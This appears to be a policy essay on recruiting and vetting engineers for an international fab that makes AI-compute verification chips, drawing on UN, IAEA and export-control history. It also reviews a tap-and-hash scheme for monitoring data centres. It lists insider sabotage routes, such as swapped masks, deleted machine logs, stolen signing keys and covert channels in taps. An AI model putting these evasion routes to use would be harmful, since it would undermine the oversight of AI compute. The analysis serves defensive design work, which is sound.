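In 1953 about 1,600 of the 3,356 staff at UN headquarters in New York were American, according to the United Nations (1953). US officials feared that some of them were Communists who might spy for Moscow.

In autumn 1949 the State Department began secretly sending the Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, brief warnings about American employees and applicants. Matthews, the Acting Secretary of State, described the arrangement in a circular to US diplomatic posts in early 1953. It is unclear whose idea it was. Matthews wrote that the department had become concerned about infiltration, but the National Archives' *Classification 138* says Lie asked for the checks, despite objections from Russia, Canada and staff groups. Lie didn't think he could dismiss anyone for being a Communist, so he had to find other grounds in the staff rules.

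In the summer of 1952, a grand jury in New York began investigating, and congressional committees held hearings. Some UN staff refused to say whether they had been Communists or spies, citing their Fifth Amendment right under the US Constitution not to incriminate themselves. One was an editor who appeared before the grand jury between 9 and 19 June. According to the United Nations, its officials then asked the editor about a 1946 job application, got no answer to some questions, and sent a letter of summary dismissal on 20 June.

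Other dismissals followed, and Lie asked three jurists, an American, a Belgian and a Briton, what he was entitled to do. They advised him not to employ any American if he had reasonable grounds to think that person had engaged, was engaging or was likely to engage in espionage or subversion against the United States. They also said the US government should give him the information he needed to decide. On 9 January 1953 President Truman issued Executive Order 10422, which set up a system for providing it.

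The Secretary-General sent the US government the name of every American he employed or was considering hiring. US officials searched the files of the FBI, military intelligence and congressional committees, and usually contacted schools, former employers and local police. If they found anything damaging, the FBI investigated further. A loyalty board then decided whether there was "reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty to the US government, and sent the Secretary-General an advisory opinion. The accused could bring a lawyer and question witnesses, but the board could withhold evidence on security grounds.

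The board could also pass on damaging information before hearing the accused. According to a State Department record, a department official told the board that such information would help the Secretary-General get rid of "undesirable Americans". The board decided to send it early in staff cases only when the rest of the investigation seemed unlikely to change the result.

The US government argued that it had a legitimate interest in keeping subversive Americans out of the UN, and that its order respected the Charter because the Secretary-General still made the final decision. Matthews also warned that if the UN rejected the arrangement, Congress would probably withhold money or make it a crime for Americans to work there without clearance. India, Canada, France and five other countries had reservations. Some delegates said privately that staff would depend so heavily on their own governments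 that the UN couldn't keep an independent workforce.

The delegates had the better argument. The Secretary-General could ignore an advisory opinion only if he could accept the consequences, and Matthews himself expected most members to follow the jurists' advice only if they thought US support depended on it. The organization's fab would be just as vulnerable to pressure if one party paid a large share of its upkeep.

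### Permanent and temporary contracts

Twenty-one Americans took their cases to the United Nations Administrative Tribunal, an internal court for staff disputes. According to one of its judgments, they argued that the UN had dismissed them on suspicion of Communist ties, that it could end a permanent contract only for reasons listed in the staff rules, and that using a constitutional right wasn't misconduct. According to another judgment (1953), the Secretary-General replied that he could receive information from governments, that nobody had lost a job for an opinion or belief, and that he didn't have to give specific reasons for ending a temporary contract.

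The tribunal ruled in August 1953, and almost every outcome depended on the type of contract. Nine of the ten people with temporary contracts lost, because the Secretary-General had wide discretion to end those contracts as long as he had no improper motive. The tenth won because the tribunal held that belonging to a political party was not by itself a reason for dismissal. All ten people whose permanent contracts he had terminated with an indemnity won. The staff rules allowed such terminations for "unsatisfactory services", but the tribunal held that the phrase meant poor work, not a refusal to answer questions elsewhere. It sent the editor's case back to an appeals board, whose first hearing had been invalid.

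Four of the winners were entitled to their jobs back, but Dag Hammarskjöld, who had succeeded Lie that April, used his right to pay compensation instead. The eleven awards totaled $170,730, an average of about $15,500, in addition to lost salary, legal costs and one person's pension rights. Hammarskjöld also asked the General Assembly for wider powers over staff conduct, including a ban on all political activity except voting and whatever his rules allowed.

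Some member states didn't want to pay the awards, so the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the Assembly could refuse. The United States and Greece said it could, while France, Britain and the Netherlands said it couldn't, according to a 1954 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Those who wanted to refuse argued that the Assembly couldn't create a court with power over the Assembly, that the Assembly controlled the budget, and that the tribunal had intruded on the Secretary-General's authority.

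The Court rejected these arguments by nine votes to three. The official summary of the International Court of Justice's *Effects of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954) gives its reasons. The Assembly had deliberately created a real court whose judgments were final. The Secretary-General signs staff contracts on behalf of the whole UN, so the whole UN has to pay when he loses a case. The Assembly can't use its control of the budget to avoid a legal debt, but it could still change the tribunal's rules for the future.

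The organization should set up a similar tribunal and give most of its engineers permanent contracts. It should also keep money in reserve for awards, so that a party can't punish an engineer by withholding its contribution. But Hammarskjöld's choice shows the limits of this protection. If the fab's director can always pay compensation instead of taking an engineer back, a determined party can still get that engineer removed, and the compensation would be small compared with the cost of running the fab. The tribunal should therefore be able to order reinstatement, perhaps to a job away from the masks and lithography machines if suspicion remains.

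### How US courts ended the programme

The loyalty checks continued for more than thirty years. William Hinton, an American farmer who wrote books about China, passed them in 1980, 1981 and 1982 to work on a grassland project in Inner Mongolia for the Food and Agriculture Organization, a UN agency. In 1983 his clearance didn't arrive. The agency said it couldn't complete his appointment without a report from Washington, so he went to the same project as an employee of the Chinese government. He got his clearance in April 1984, after suing.

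The government was already losing in court over the programme. In *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984), the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit held that the order violated the free speech rights of applicants to the World Health Organization. In Hinton's case, the government defended the order by citing the President's authority over foreign affairs. It argued that Americans at international organizations in effect represented the United States. The UN might, it said, put a disloyal American on a team meant to balance its members' interests and wrongly think that US interests were fairly represented. This argument is hard to reconcile with Article 100, which says that staff answer only to the UN.

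In *Hinton v. Devine*, Judge Troutman (1986) struck down the whole order. Investigators looked for "derogatory information", which the order never defined, so applicants couldn't know which opinions or friendships might count against them. He thought the government was trying to keep out people whose politics it disliked. According to Roy (1986), in *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional*, Troutman banned the government from telling any international organization about any US citizen's loyalty. The government then moved to drop its appeal. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) still contained the loyalty board's rules, although the ruling had left the board with little it could lawfully do.

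The National Archives says that the programme's investigators found very few people with Communist ties, and that by 1975 the FBI thought the main problem at the UN was Russian nationals, whom the programme didn't cover. A US official told Congress in about 1963 that the programme had led to one dismissal, but that "in many instances" the UN had decided against hiring someone because of it. Those applicants would seldom have known why they were rejected, so they could hardly have appealed.

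Hinton's case shows that a government can block a recruit by not replying. The organization should set a deadline for each party's comments and treat silence as consent. It also shouldn't assume that national courts will protect its staff. American courts stopped the loyalty programme because Americans could sue their own government and win, but an engineer from China or Russia would have little chance of winning such a suit at home.

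### Yakimetz and the hold of secondment

The Soviet Union controlled its citizens at the UN more simply, by letting almost all of them work there only on secondment. Under secondment, a government lends an official for a fixed period and then takes him back, so it keeps control of his long-term career and usually of his family's future. In 1978 a US court convicted two Soviet employees of the UN of spying, which suggests that the FBI had reason for its concern.

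Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet citizen, worked for the UN from 1969 to 1974 and returned in 1977 on a five-year secondment, according to the International Court of Justice's *Reading of the Advisory Opinion* (1987). He checked Russian translations and later moved to a planning office. The UN extended his contract to 26 December 1983. On 8 February 1983 the head of his office told him he would ask for a further extension. Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States on 9 February and resigned from his posts in the Soviet government on 10 February.

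In November the UN told him it wouldn't renew his contract. The *New York Times* quoted one of the Secretary-General's closest aides as saying that an extension needed Soviet consent and "the Soviets refused". Another senior official wrote to the newspaper that a person on loan goes home unless his government agrees otherwise.

Yakimetz cited a General Assembly resolution that promised staff with five years of good service "every reasonable consideration" for a career appointment. He argued that the UN couldn't have considered him properly if its officials wrongly believed they needed Moscow's permission. The Secretary-General conceded that no law prevented a career appointment, but said he had weighed all the circumstances and decided in the UN's interest.

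The Administrative Tribunal accepted this. It held that renewing a secondment requires the government's consent because the government is lending its own official. A career appointment doesn't require that consent, but the Secretary-General was free to refuse one. The International Court of Justice reviewed the judgment in 1987 (summarized in United Nations, 1987). The judges agreed unanimously that the tribunal had addressed whether a legal obstacle existed, and held by 11 votes to 3 that it hadn't misread the Charter.

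The Court could correct legal errors but couldn't retry the case. It noted that the tribunal had accepted the Secretary-General's word without asking when or how he had considered Yakimetz. The tribunal could have read the officials' public remarks as evidence that the lack of Soviet consent had mattered more than the Secretary-General admitted, but didn't. A Secretary-General who privately gave in to a government could therefore win such a case by saying he had considered everything.

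Secondment would make recruiting easier, because chipmakers employ most of the engineers the organization needs, and many of them would be more willing to come for three years if they could have their old jobs back. But an engineer on loan from SMIC or Intel would know that his next promotion depended on a company his government could pressure. The organization could use seconded engineers to train others while the fab was starting up, then rely on its own employees once it began making verification chips for use.

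An engineer who falls out with his government also needs somewhere to live. Yakimetz could apply for asylum in the United States because the UN's headquarters are there. The fab's host could promise residence to any employee and his family, but other parties might fear that it wanted to keep engineers who knew the recipe. The same promise from several countries, including some neutral ones, would be safer.

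The tribunal also cited a "widely held belief" that people who break their ties with their home countries no longer qualify for UN employment. The Court found that some delegates had expressed this view in 1953, but the Assembly had never adopted it in a resolution. The belief could easily reappear at the fab, however. If China were entitled to a fixed number of posts and one of its engineers sought asylum, Beijing would probably say that he no longer counted as Chinese and demand a replacement.

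### How a state can refuse an IAEA inspector

The IAEA hires inspectors and assigns them to particular countries in separate steps. The Director General hires them under rules similar to the UN's, with the approval of the agency's board of 35 member states. Before an inspector can work in a country with a standard safeguards agreement, the Director General sends its government the inspector's name, nationality, qualifications and grade. The government has 30 days to say whether it accepts the inspector. If it objects, the agency has to propose someone else. The government can also withdraw its acceptance later.

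Under the additional protocol, a stricter agreement that many states have also signed, a government accepts an inspector by default if it doesn't object within three months. This rule would have solved Hinton's problem. If a state refuses so many people that inspections suffer, the Director General can refer the matter to the board, but the agreement doesn't limit the number of refusals.

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors, reportedly eight French and German citizens. It had removed another shortly before. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said the agency had lost about a third of its most experienced inspectors for Iran, including people with unique knowledge of enrichment. Iran said it was responding to Western governments' political use of the agency. Grossi acknowledged that the agreement formally allowed the withdrawals but called them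 disproportionate and unprecedented. Iran had barred more inspectors in January 2007, when it refused 38 after the UN imposed sanctions, but the 2023 withdrawals removed a large part of the agency's expertise on its programme.

In November 2024 Iran told Grossi that it would consider accepting four experienced inspectors. The agency's board criticised Iran's lack of cooperation a few days later, and Iran didn't accept the inspectors. In July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency and the remaining inspectors left the country, though a few returned in August.

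States have this right to refuse inspectors because they are admitting foreigners to their own secret sites. At the fab, only the host would have that reason. The other parties would be objecting to people in a building they all shared, and a party that refused a good inspector would make its own chips less trustworthy too. But a party that had already planted a Trojan might want a good inspector removed because he might find it.

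Separating employment from access could still be useful, because if one party distrusted an engineer, the organization could keep him out of the mask store without dismissing him. It would need to limit such objections, or a party could copy Iran and remove the few people who understood the most sensitive machines. Under the treaty banning chemical weapons, a state can't remove anyone from an inspection team after receiving notice of the inspection. To help limit objections, the fab could adopt a similar rule and refuse to change an inspection team once the team had begun to examine a batch of chips.

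The host could also block people by refusing them visas. When the United States refused one to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, in 1988, the UN General Assembly moved its meeting to Geneva so that he could address it. A fab can't move, so the host would have to agree in advance to admit everyone the organization appointed.

### Three rules for recruitment

The organization could vet recruits itself, without outside interference, give each party a veto over every recruit, or reserve a quota of posts for each party's nationals.

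| Rule | Who could block recruitment | Who could plant an agent | Effect on skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own vetting alone | The director, and the host through visas | Any government, if its agent has a clean record | Best, because the organization can hire anyone |
| Veto for each party | Any party | Any party whose agent the others don't recognise | Worst, because the most experienced people are easy to target |
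| National quotas | Each party, for its own posts, if it nominates the candidates | Each party, through the candidates it nominates | Uneven, because some parties have few chip engineers |

On its own, the organization could check an engineer's degrees, past employers and references, but it would have no intelligence service to find out whether the engineer was secretly working for a national one. The engineer's government would often know, but would have the least reason to say so. Rival governments might know something, but they could also invent or exaggerate accusations.

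Even honest accusations would mostly be wrong. Suppose the fab has 100 employees, one of whom is an agent, and that rival governments suspect 80% of agents but also 5% of innocent people. They would name about five innocent employees and have an 80% chance of naming the agent, so only about one accusation in seven would be correct. Dismissing everyone named would be unfair and wasteful, but the organization could give them less sensitive jobs while it looked for evidence.

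A veto would reassure the parties most, and it would also do the most damage. Suppose that only eight people in the world have the right experience for a senior lithography job and are willing to take it. If each of ten parties independently rejects a fifth of candidates, the chance that all eight fail to get through is

(1 − 0.8¹⁰)⁸ ≈ 0.40

If each party rejects only a tenth, the chance falls to about 3%. Real vetoes wouldn't be independent, however. If the United States rejected every Chinese engineer and China rejected every American, the fab would depend on third countries for staff. Many of the most experienced people in those countries are from Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which one side or the other might also distrust. A veto also doesn't reliably keep agents out, because a government won't reject its own.

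Quotas would guarantee that each side had people inside the fab. They would also make it easier to pair rivals in posts where they could watch each other. But fixed quotas encourage governments to treat the posts as theirs. If a government chose the candidates, it could send a well-qualified agent, or leave a post empty to slow the work. A party with no chip industry might have nobody who had ever run a fab. The UN partly avoids these problems by setting a target range for each country instead of reserving particular jobs for it.

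The organization would probably do best to vet candidates itself and adopt limited forms of the other two rules. Candidates would apply to it directly, without a government's nomination. It would aim for a mix of nationalities and cap each at perhaps a quarter of the staff, but could leave a party below its target if no qualified person applied. Each party would have 60 days to comment on a candidate.

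Each party could also refuse one person a year without giving a reason, which would exclude that person from sensitive work but not from employment. With ten parties and 100 staff, one refusal each could affect a tenth of the workforce in a year, and three each could affect almost a third. The IAEA lost about that share of its most experienced inspectors for Iran in 2023. No team should lose more than one person a year this way, and that person should stay long enough to train a successor unless there is evidence against them. For any further objection, the party would have to show its evidence to an independent panel, and the engineer should be able to answer it. Governments will sometimes withhold evidence to protect a source, and the panel will then have to let the engineer stay.

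This arrangement would give the director a great deal of power, so the parties should each have a veto over that one appointment. Similarly, any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block a candidate for Secretary-General. In 1981 China repeatedly vetoed a third term for Kurt Waldheim, and the United States blocked his main rival, before the Council agreed on Javier Pérez de Cuéllar. To keep the fab running during a dispute like that, the parties should choose a deputy at the same time as each director, and let the deputy take over if they can't agree on a successor.

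## Nationality rules for chip engineers

Even if every party accepts an engineer, a government can stop them from working at the fab, because some export laws control what people do as well as what companies ship. The US restrictions of October 2022 on chipmaking machines also barred "US persons" from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence. The term covers US citizens, permanent residents and anyone else in the United States. This was the first time US export controls on China had extended to people, according to *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms* (Gordon, 2022).

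### Five days' notice

The US Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rules on Friday 7 October 2022. The part about US persons took effect the following Wednesday, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). TTNews' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory* reported that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, three big American makers of chipmaking equipment, began withdrawing staff that week from YMTC, China's most advanced memory-chip maker.

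American suppliers had dozens of employees at YMTC's plant. They stopped supporting the machines there and suspended the installation of new ones, according to Asia Business Daily's *Due to Biden's Export Controls... US Semiconductor Equipment Companies Begin Halting Support*. KLA told its staff in China to stop sales and service to all advanced fabs, and SK Hynix was among the customers affected, according to *KLA to stop chip tool supply to customers in China* (Roh and Bae, 2022). Lam removed its American engineers from its Chinese operations, according to S&P Global. Even ASML, a Dutch company, told its US staff to stop dealing with Chinese customers.

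Chinese companies lost people too. Gordon reported that Naura, which makes chipmaking equipment, told its American employees to stop research work immediately. Evertiq, a trade news site, relayed reports of resignations at YMTC, the memory maker CXMT and two other Chinese sites. Shen reported in *China's top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside* that two US citizens at AMEC, another Chinese equipment maker, were no longer on its list of "core technical personnel" but remained employees.

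Three weeks after the announcement, BIS clarified that the rule was narrower than many companies had feared. US persons needed a licence to authorise or carry out deliveries to advanced Chinese fabs, or to service machines there, but not to do clerical work, according to Daily Maverick's *US ban on Americans aiding China chip firms narrower than feared* (2022). The suppliers had withdrawn their staff before BIS clarified the rule. The organization should expect its own suppliers and American employees to be as cautious whenever a new rule is unclear.

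It is hard to say how much the withdrawals hurt YMTC. BIS put the company on a separate list of restricted buyers the same week, and TTNews wasn't sure which measure made the suppliers leave. One of its sources thought YMTC could keep some production lines going with stockpiled components. YMTC and CXMT are still China's two dominant memory-chip makers, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. But YMTC is large and has many engineers of its own. A small fab would be in more trouble if it lost the only person who understood a machine.

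### What the US-person rule covers now

As of August 2026, the US federal regulation *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* (eCFR) mainly covers deliveries and servicing at advanced-chip fabs in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, where the fabs belong to companies based in those countries. For processors and other logic chips, "advanced" means roughly 16 nm or below, so a 130 nm or 28 nm fab would not count as advanced.

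If the organization built its fab in Malaysia, this part of the rule wouldn't affect its American engineers. Even in China, they could probably repair most of the fab's machines, but they might need a licence to approve the delivery of certain advanced machines, because the rule restricts those regardless of what the buyer uses them for.

One part of the rule applies whatever the process node. US persons need a licence for any employment that they know may benefit Chinese military intelligence, wherever they do the work, and BIS would normally refuse it. If the agreement covered a data centre run by Chinese military intelligence, an American engineer who made its verification chips without a licence might be breaking the law. The engineer could argue that a chip that limits a data centre doesn't benefit its owner, but few engineers would want to rely on that argument in court.

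US government employees and contractors are exempt from that part of the rule when they work on an authorised government programme. The eCFR text has no similar exemption for the staff of an international organization. The simplest legal way for an American to work at the fab might therefore be to work for the US government, which the other parties would strongly oppose.

In 2023 BIS added an exemption to the rule to avoid unduly restricting Americans who work for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The exemption doesn't cover majority Chinese-owned companies, and it isn't clear whether an international organization counts as a company, so the organization should ask for an exemption that names it.

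Dutch and Japanese engineers may soon face similar limits in China. The March 2026 draft of the *MATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would press allied governments to refuse licences for servicing at certain Chinese plants, but a June version (House Rules Committee, 2026) seems to drop that automatic refusal. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to add the bill to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed.

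### Showing a machine manual to a colleague

When someone in the United States shows controlled technology or source code to a foreigner, US law treats this as a "deemed export" to the foreigner's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A similar rule, with some exceptions, covers disclosures outside the United States, which are called "deemed reexports". For example, if an American supplier's technician in Malaysia explained a controlled repair to a Chinese engineer, the explanation would count as an export to China.

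The technician needs a licence only if sending the same information to China would require one. Most knowledge about older machines can be sent there without one, so deemed-export rules should cause little trouble at 130 nm. At 28 nm, the manuals and repair advice for immersion lithography machines are more likely to need a licence.

The rule covers source code but not the compiled program that runs on a machine. A Chinese engineer could therefore operate the machine, but a Chinese inspector might need American permission to check its source code for hidden functions. The licences for the machines should cover inspectors as well as staff.

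US permanent residents are exempt from the deemed-export rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*. A Chinese citizen with a green card can therefore read documents that a Chinese colleague without one can't. But the green card also makes him a US person, so he can't service an advanced fab in China.

People also change nationality. Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) reported that AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin, gave up his US citizenship and became a Chinese citizen again. An engineer at the fab who did the same might lose access to manuals he had used the week before, so the organization would need to know about the change beforehand.

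A general licence for the staff might come with conditions. Since 2024, US rules have let some companies share technology for the most advanced transistors with their existing foreign employees. The US chip industry's trade association notes that these companies must tell BIS when such an employee resigns or loses their job (SIA 2024). Other parties would probably object if the organization had to report on their citizens to the US government.

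### Taiwanese and South Korean engineers

In Taiwan, leaking "national core key technologies" abroad is punishable by up to 12 years in prison. People who work on such technologies with government funding also need permission to travel to China. Taiwan's list of these technologies doesn't include 28 nm processes, so a Taiwanese engineer could work at the fab without breaking these laws. They would still have to keep their former employer's trade secrets.

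Recruiting in Taiwan could be harder than employing people from there. Taiwanese prosecutors regularly investigate Chinese companies that hire chip engineers on the island without permission. An international body that China helped to fund should get written approval before advertising jobs there, even though it isn't a Chinese company. China might also object to a treaty organization employing Taiwanese staff. United Nations offices don't accept a Taiwanese passport as identification, even from visitors.

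South Korea's list of protected technologies is more of a problem, because it has included foundry processes at 30 nm and below. An engineer who had learned a 28 nm process at Samsung could take his general skills to the organization, but he might commit a crime by passing on details of the process. General skills and process details aren't always easy to tell apart. South Korean law also lets companies in strategic industries ask key specialists to agree to limits on working for foreign competitors. Samsung might not regard the organization as a competitor, but the engineer would be wise to ask before he resigned.

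### Chinese engineers and Article 7

China's export control law, like the American one, can treat information given to a foreigner as an export, but China has little reason to protect 130 nm or 28 nm processes that its rivals already have. Travel restrictions are a more likely obstacle. Chinese state bodies and state-owned companies often keep employees' passports, and the government can cite national security to stop citizens from leaving. The organization could lose a Chinese engineer who went home for a holiday and couldn't come back.

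Other parties would probably worry most about Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. It requires Chinese citizens and organizations to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. The article has no exception for older technology or for the staff of international organizations. Chinese officials reply that the same law requires intelligence agencies to respect people's lawful rights and doesn't authorize illegal acts abroad.

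China could promise in the treaty not to use Article 7 against the fab's staff, but nobody outside the Chinese government could check whether it kept that promise. But the article probably matters less than it first appears, because a government that wants help from one of its citizens can offer money, appeal to patriotism or threaten his family without a special law. The parties should assume that any of them could recruit an agent at the fab, and should arrange the work so that one agent can't do much harm.

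| Rule | 130 nm | 28 nm | Could a treaty waive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-person rule | Mostly doesn't apply, except for work that benefits military intelligence | The same | Yes, if the United States also changed its regulations or law |
| US deemed exports | Seldom matter | Matter for some machines | Yes, in the same way |
| Taiwan's core-technology laws | Don't apply | Don't apply | Only with Taiwan's consent, probably outside the treaty |
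| South Korea's core-technology law | Doesn't apply | Probably applies | Yes, if South Korea joined or gave separate approval |
| Chinese travel and technology limits | Depend on the engineer's employer and past work | The same | Yes, but officials could still delay a passport |
| China's Article 7 | Applies | Applies | On paper, but nobody could check |

### The jobs that matter most

Most machines process every chip on a wafer the same way, so the organization can concentrate on the few jobs where one person could do the most harm. The table gives an illustrative guess at how many posts would need someone on duty.

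| Job | What a saboteur could do | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Process integration | Approve a harmful change to the recipe, or explain away a suspicious test result | 3 |
| Mask store and lithography | Use an altered mask for a few wafers, then put the approved one back | 6 |
| Machine software | Change settings and delete the record of the change | 3 |
| Test | Pass altered chips, or remove some before inspectors count them | 5 |
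| Key loading | Copy the secret keys that let chips sign certificates | 3 |

Process integration engineers make the hundreds of steps in chipmaking work together. They need to know the whole recipe, and they often send unusual wafers through the fab to investigate a fault. A saboteur in this job would have a ready excuse for almost anything he did. The organization could require these engineers to describe each experiment in advance, and could destroy the wafers afterwards in front of observers.

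Key loading is the most dangerous job because a thief who copied a chip's secret key could sign false certificates on an ordinary computer, without putting a Trojan in the chip. The real chip would still work perfectly. It would be safer for each chip to create its own key and never release it. The loading station would then record only the matching public key, which inspectors use to check signatures.

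The station would still have to confirm, using a master key, that each public key belonged to a genuine chip. Anyone who stole the master key could make a counterfeit chip look genuine. The parties could split the master key so that several of them had to take part each time the station used it. They could also move key loading out of the fab, so that no engineer who knew how to alter the chips could also certify them.

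### The cost of working in pairs

For each of these posts, the organization could have two people on duty, one from each of two rival blocs. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168/40 = 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If holidays, illness and training take up 15% of their time, it takes 4.2/0.85, or about five. Twenty posts with two people on duty at each would therefore need about 200 people.

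The engineers would cost $30 million a year, at the $150,000 each assumed earlier. Half of them would be needed even without the pairing, so the extra cost is about $15 million a year, or a quarter of the $59 million assumed for the fab's upkeep. Over one year of production and five years on standby, this would add $18 to the cost of each of the five million chips, which the parties could afford.

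Finding the people would be harder. If the organization's fab needed 150 people without pairing, which is somewhat more than DMEA's foundry employs and far fewer than IHP does, it would need about 250 with pairing. The extra 100 couldn't be ordinary guards, because they would have to understand the machines well enough to notice a partner misusing them.

The organization could reduce the number from 200 to about 77 by making wafers only during the day. At 40 hours a week, the same twenty posts would need about 47 people. Still keeping a pair on guard at all times at three points, such as the entrance and the mask store, would take another 30 people.

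The disadvantage is that a wafer could take about six months, compared with six weeks in a fab running day and night. Some steps also have to follow each other within hours, because a freshly cleaned surface soon picks up oxide and dirt. The engineers would have to plan each day so that no wafer stopped between two such steps.

Pairing works only if the two people don't collude. Suppose a saboteur has one accomplice among the hundred people from the other bloc, and the organization chooses partners at random for each shift. The chance that the two work together at least once in 100 shifts (about six months) is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. In a job with only ten qualified partners, they would be paired far sooner. A different pair should therefore check any important action, such as a change of mask, before the wafers move on.

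Filling each sensitive post with a pair, one person from each bloc, would also make the fab more vulnerable to a rule like the US one of October 2022. If Washington withdrew its citizens at five days' notice and one bloc's members of the pairs were all American, every sensitive post would lose half its staff. The fab would then have to stop or let the other bloc work unwatched. Each bloc should therefore choose people of several nationalities, and the organization should train a reserve from countries that both blocs accept.

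### Where the engineers are

The choice of node strongly affects who is available to hire. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, so a large share of the people who run such processes probably work there. If the other parties rejected most Chinese candidates for sensitive posts, a 28 nm fab would compete for a much smaller group in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Europe, Japan and Singapore.

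Engineers with 130 nm experience are more widely spread. Germany, Israel, Malaysia and Singapore all have fabs that run old processes, and the last two have good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Many of the people who introduced 130 nm around 2001 are still working. Someone who was 30 then is now about 55, and might welcome a last job that didn't involve keeping up with the newest technology. The organization should hire them early and have them train younger staff, because most will have retired by the time the fab needs its second generation of engineers.

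The organization could also recruit machine makers' local service staff. If new US rules ended ASML's servicing in China, it could compete with Chinese companies for ASML's local engineers, though the other parties would have to trust those engineers with the fab's most sensitive machines.

### What screening could detect

The checks for intelligence links that Aarne and Petrie propose can find a gap in someone's career, unexplained money, or a former job at a company known to work for an intelligence service. These signs are worth looking for because a careless agent may have one, though a well-prepared agent will probably have none. Even governments with full access to their own records miss agents. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests while he was spying for Moscow.

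The test could also easily be too strict. Many Chinese engineers studied at universities with military research programmes or worked for partly state-owned companies, and many of the Americans best suited to the job have done military work. If the organization rejected everyone with a link to a government's security work, it would lose people such as DMEA's engineers, who already know how to run a small, secure fab. It should check whether applicants have worked in intelligence, and judge other links by what the person did.

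A check at recruitment also can't reveal what will happen later. Suppose the organization employs 200 people for ten years, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of becoming an agent, perhaps because of debt or a threat to a relative. Even if nobody was an agent at the start, the chance that at least one person becomes one is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Repeating the checks every few years would help, but looking at someone's bank account wouldn't reveal a threat to his parents.

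Testing the finished chips would make up for only part of this weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining about one in 1,000. They calculate that this sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of 1,000 altered chips. By the same method, the chance is about 10% for 100 altered chips and 0.1% for a single one. A state that wanted to cheat on a huge training run would need to alter many chips, but Aarne and Petrie point out that stealing a powerful model might take only one altered chip.

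An honest employee whom a government is trying to recruit may be the best source of warning, but he will stay silent if he expects to lose his job. The organization should promise that anyone who reports an approach keeps his pay and grade, even if it has to move him away from the masks and keys temporarily. It should also offer to help his family leave the country if someone has threatened them.

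## Verification without a jointly owned fab

The purpose of licensing a process, getting permits and recruiting staff for the organization's fab would be to produce one chip that every party trusts. The parties would not need the fab if each could rely on a different chip or check ordinary chips well enough.

### Each side brings its own chips

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system in which rivals never have to trust the same digital chip. The parties leave the AI chips unchanged and monitor the data going in and out of them. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

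Suppose the United States is checking a Chinese data centre. American devices called network taps receive a copy of the data entering and leaving each group of AI servers. They turn each batch of data into a hash, a short string of digits that would change completely if anyone altered the data but doesn't reveal the data's contents. Only the hashes leave the building, and China keeps the data.

Later, the United States picks some of the hashes at random, and China has to produce the data behind them in a sealed room inside its own data centre. The room holds at least three small sets of computers, including one trusted by China, one by the United States and one by a third country. Each set checks that the data match the hash, repeats the AI computation, and checks that the result is the same and within the rules. All the sets have to agree before any answer leaves the room.

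China would worry that an American tap might send out more than hashes. A fibre splitter gives China a copy of everything the tap sends. In its simplest form, the splitter is two strands of glass fused together. China calculates the same hashes from its own records and compares them with the copy. A malicious tap could still hide data in tiny variations in its light or timing, so Chinese equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and then into fresh light before the message leaves the building. Another splitter lets the Americans confirm that China didn't change the message. Both sides have to trust the splitters, but these contain no circuits, and an inspector can check them with a microscope.

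Repeating an AI computation takes fast processors, which are too complex for even one side to secure completely. Cankaya proposes controlling each one with a small, simple device that passes on the inputs but withholds the answer China claimed. A compromised processor then can't repeat China's answer and has to do the computation to match it.

If a share s of the computations breaks the rules and the Americans check m of them at random, the chance of picking at least one violation is 1 − (1 − s)^m. If violations made up 1% of the work, 300 checks would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. If they made up 0.1%, the same chance would take 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the data centre's size.

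Cankaya also has an argument against the fab itself. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. This is a serious warning, although those researchers didn't have a factory where both sides could watch the chips being made.

### What the scheme assumes

Under Cankaya's rules, a party should distrust any processor that its own country didn't make and assemble, even after inspecting it. The United States and China can both make simple processors at home, but most other states would have to rely on an ally's chips or on the two rivals checking each other.

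The scheme also depends on guards and cameras. The parties would continuously monitor who enters the data centre, what they touch, the cables to the taps, and any suspicious radio signals or sounds. They would sometimes take optical parts to a laboratory. To avoid sharing a fab, they would have to accept foreign equipment and regular inspections at every data centre the agreement covers.

The system also depends on cheats wanting to stay hidden. A government willing to break the agreement openly could unplug the taps, and the system would show only that they had been unplugged. The verification chip has the same limit if it only reports violations.

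One critic of the draft objected that the parties would still need a trusted way to track AI chips, because a government and its companies could secretly build a data centre. The author agreed but thought the solution was more political than technical. The objection is correct, but it applies equally to verification chips from the organization's fab, since a secret data centre could use AI chips without them.

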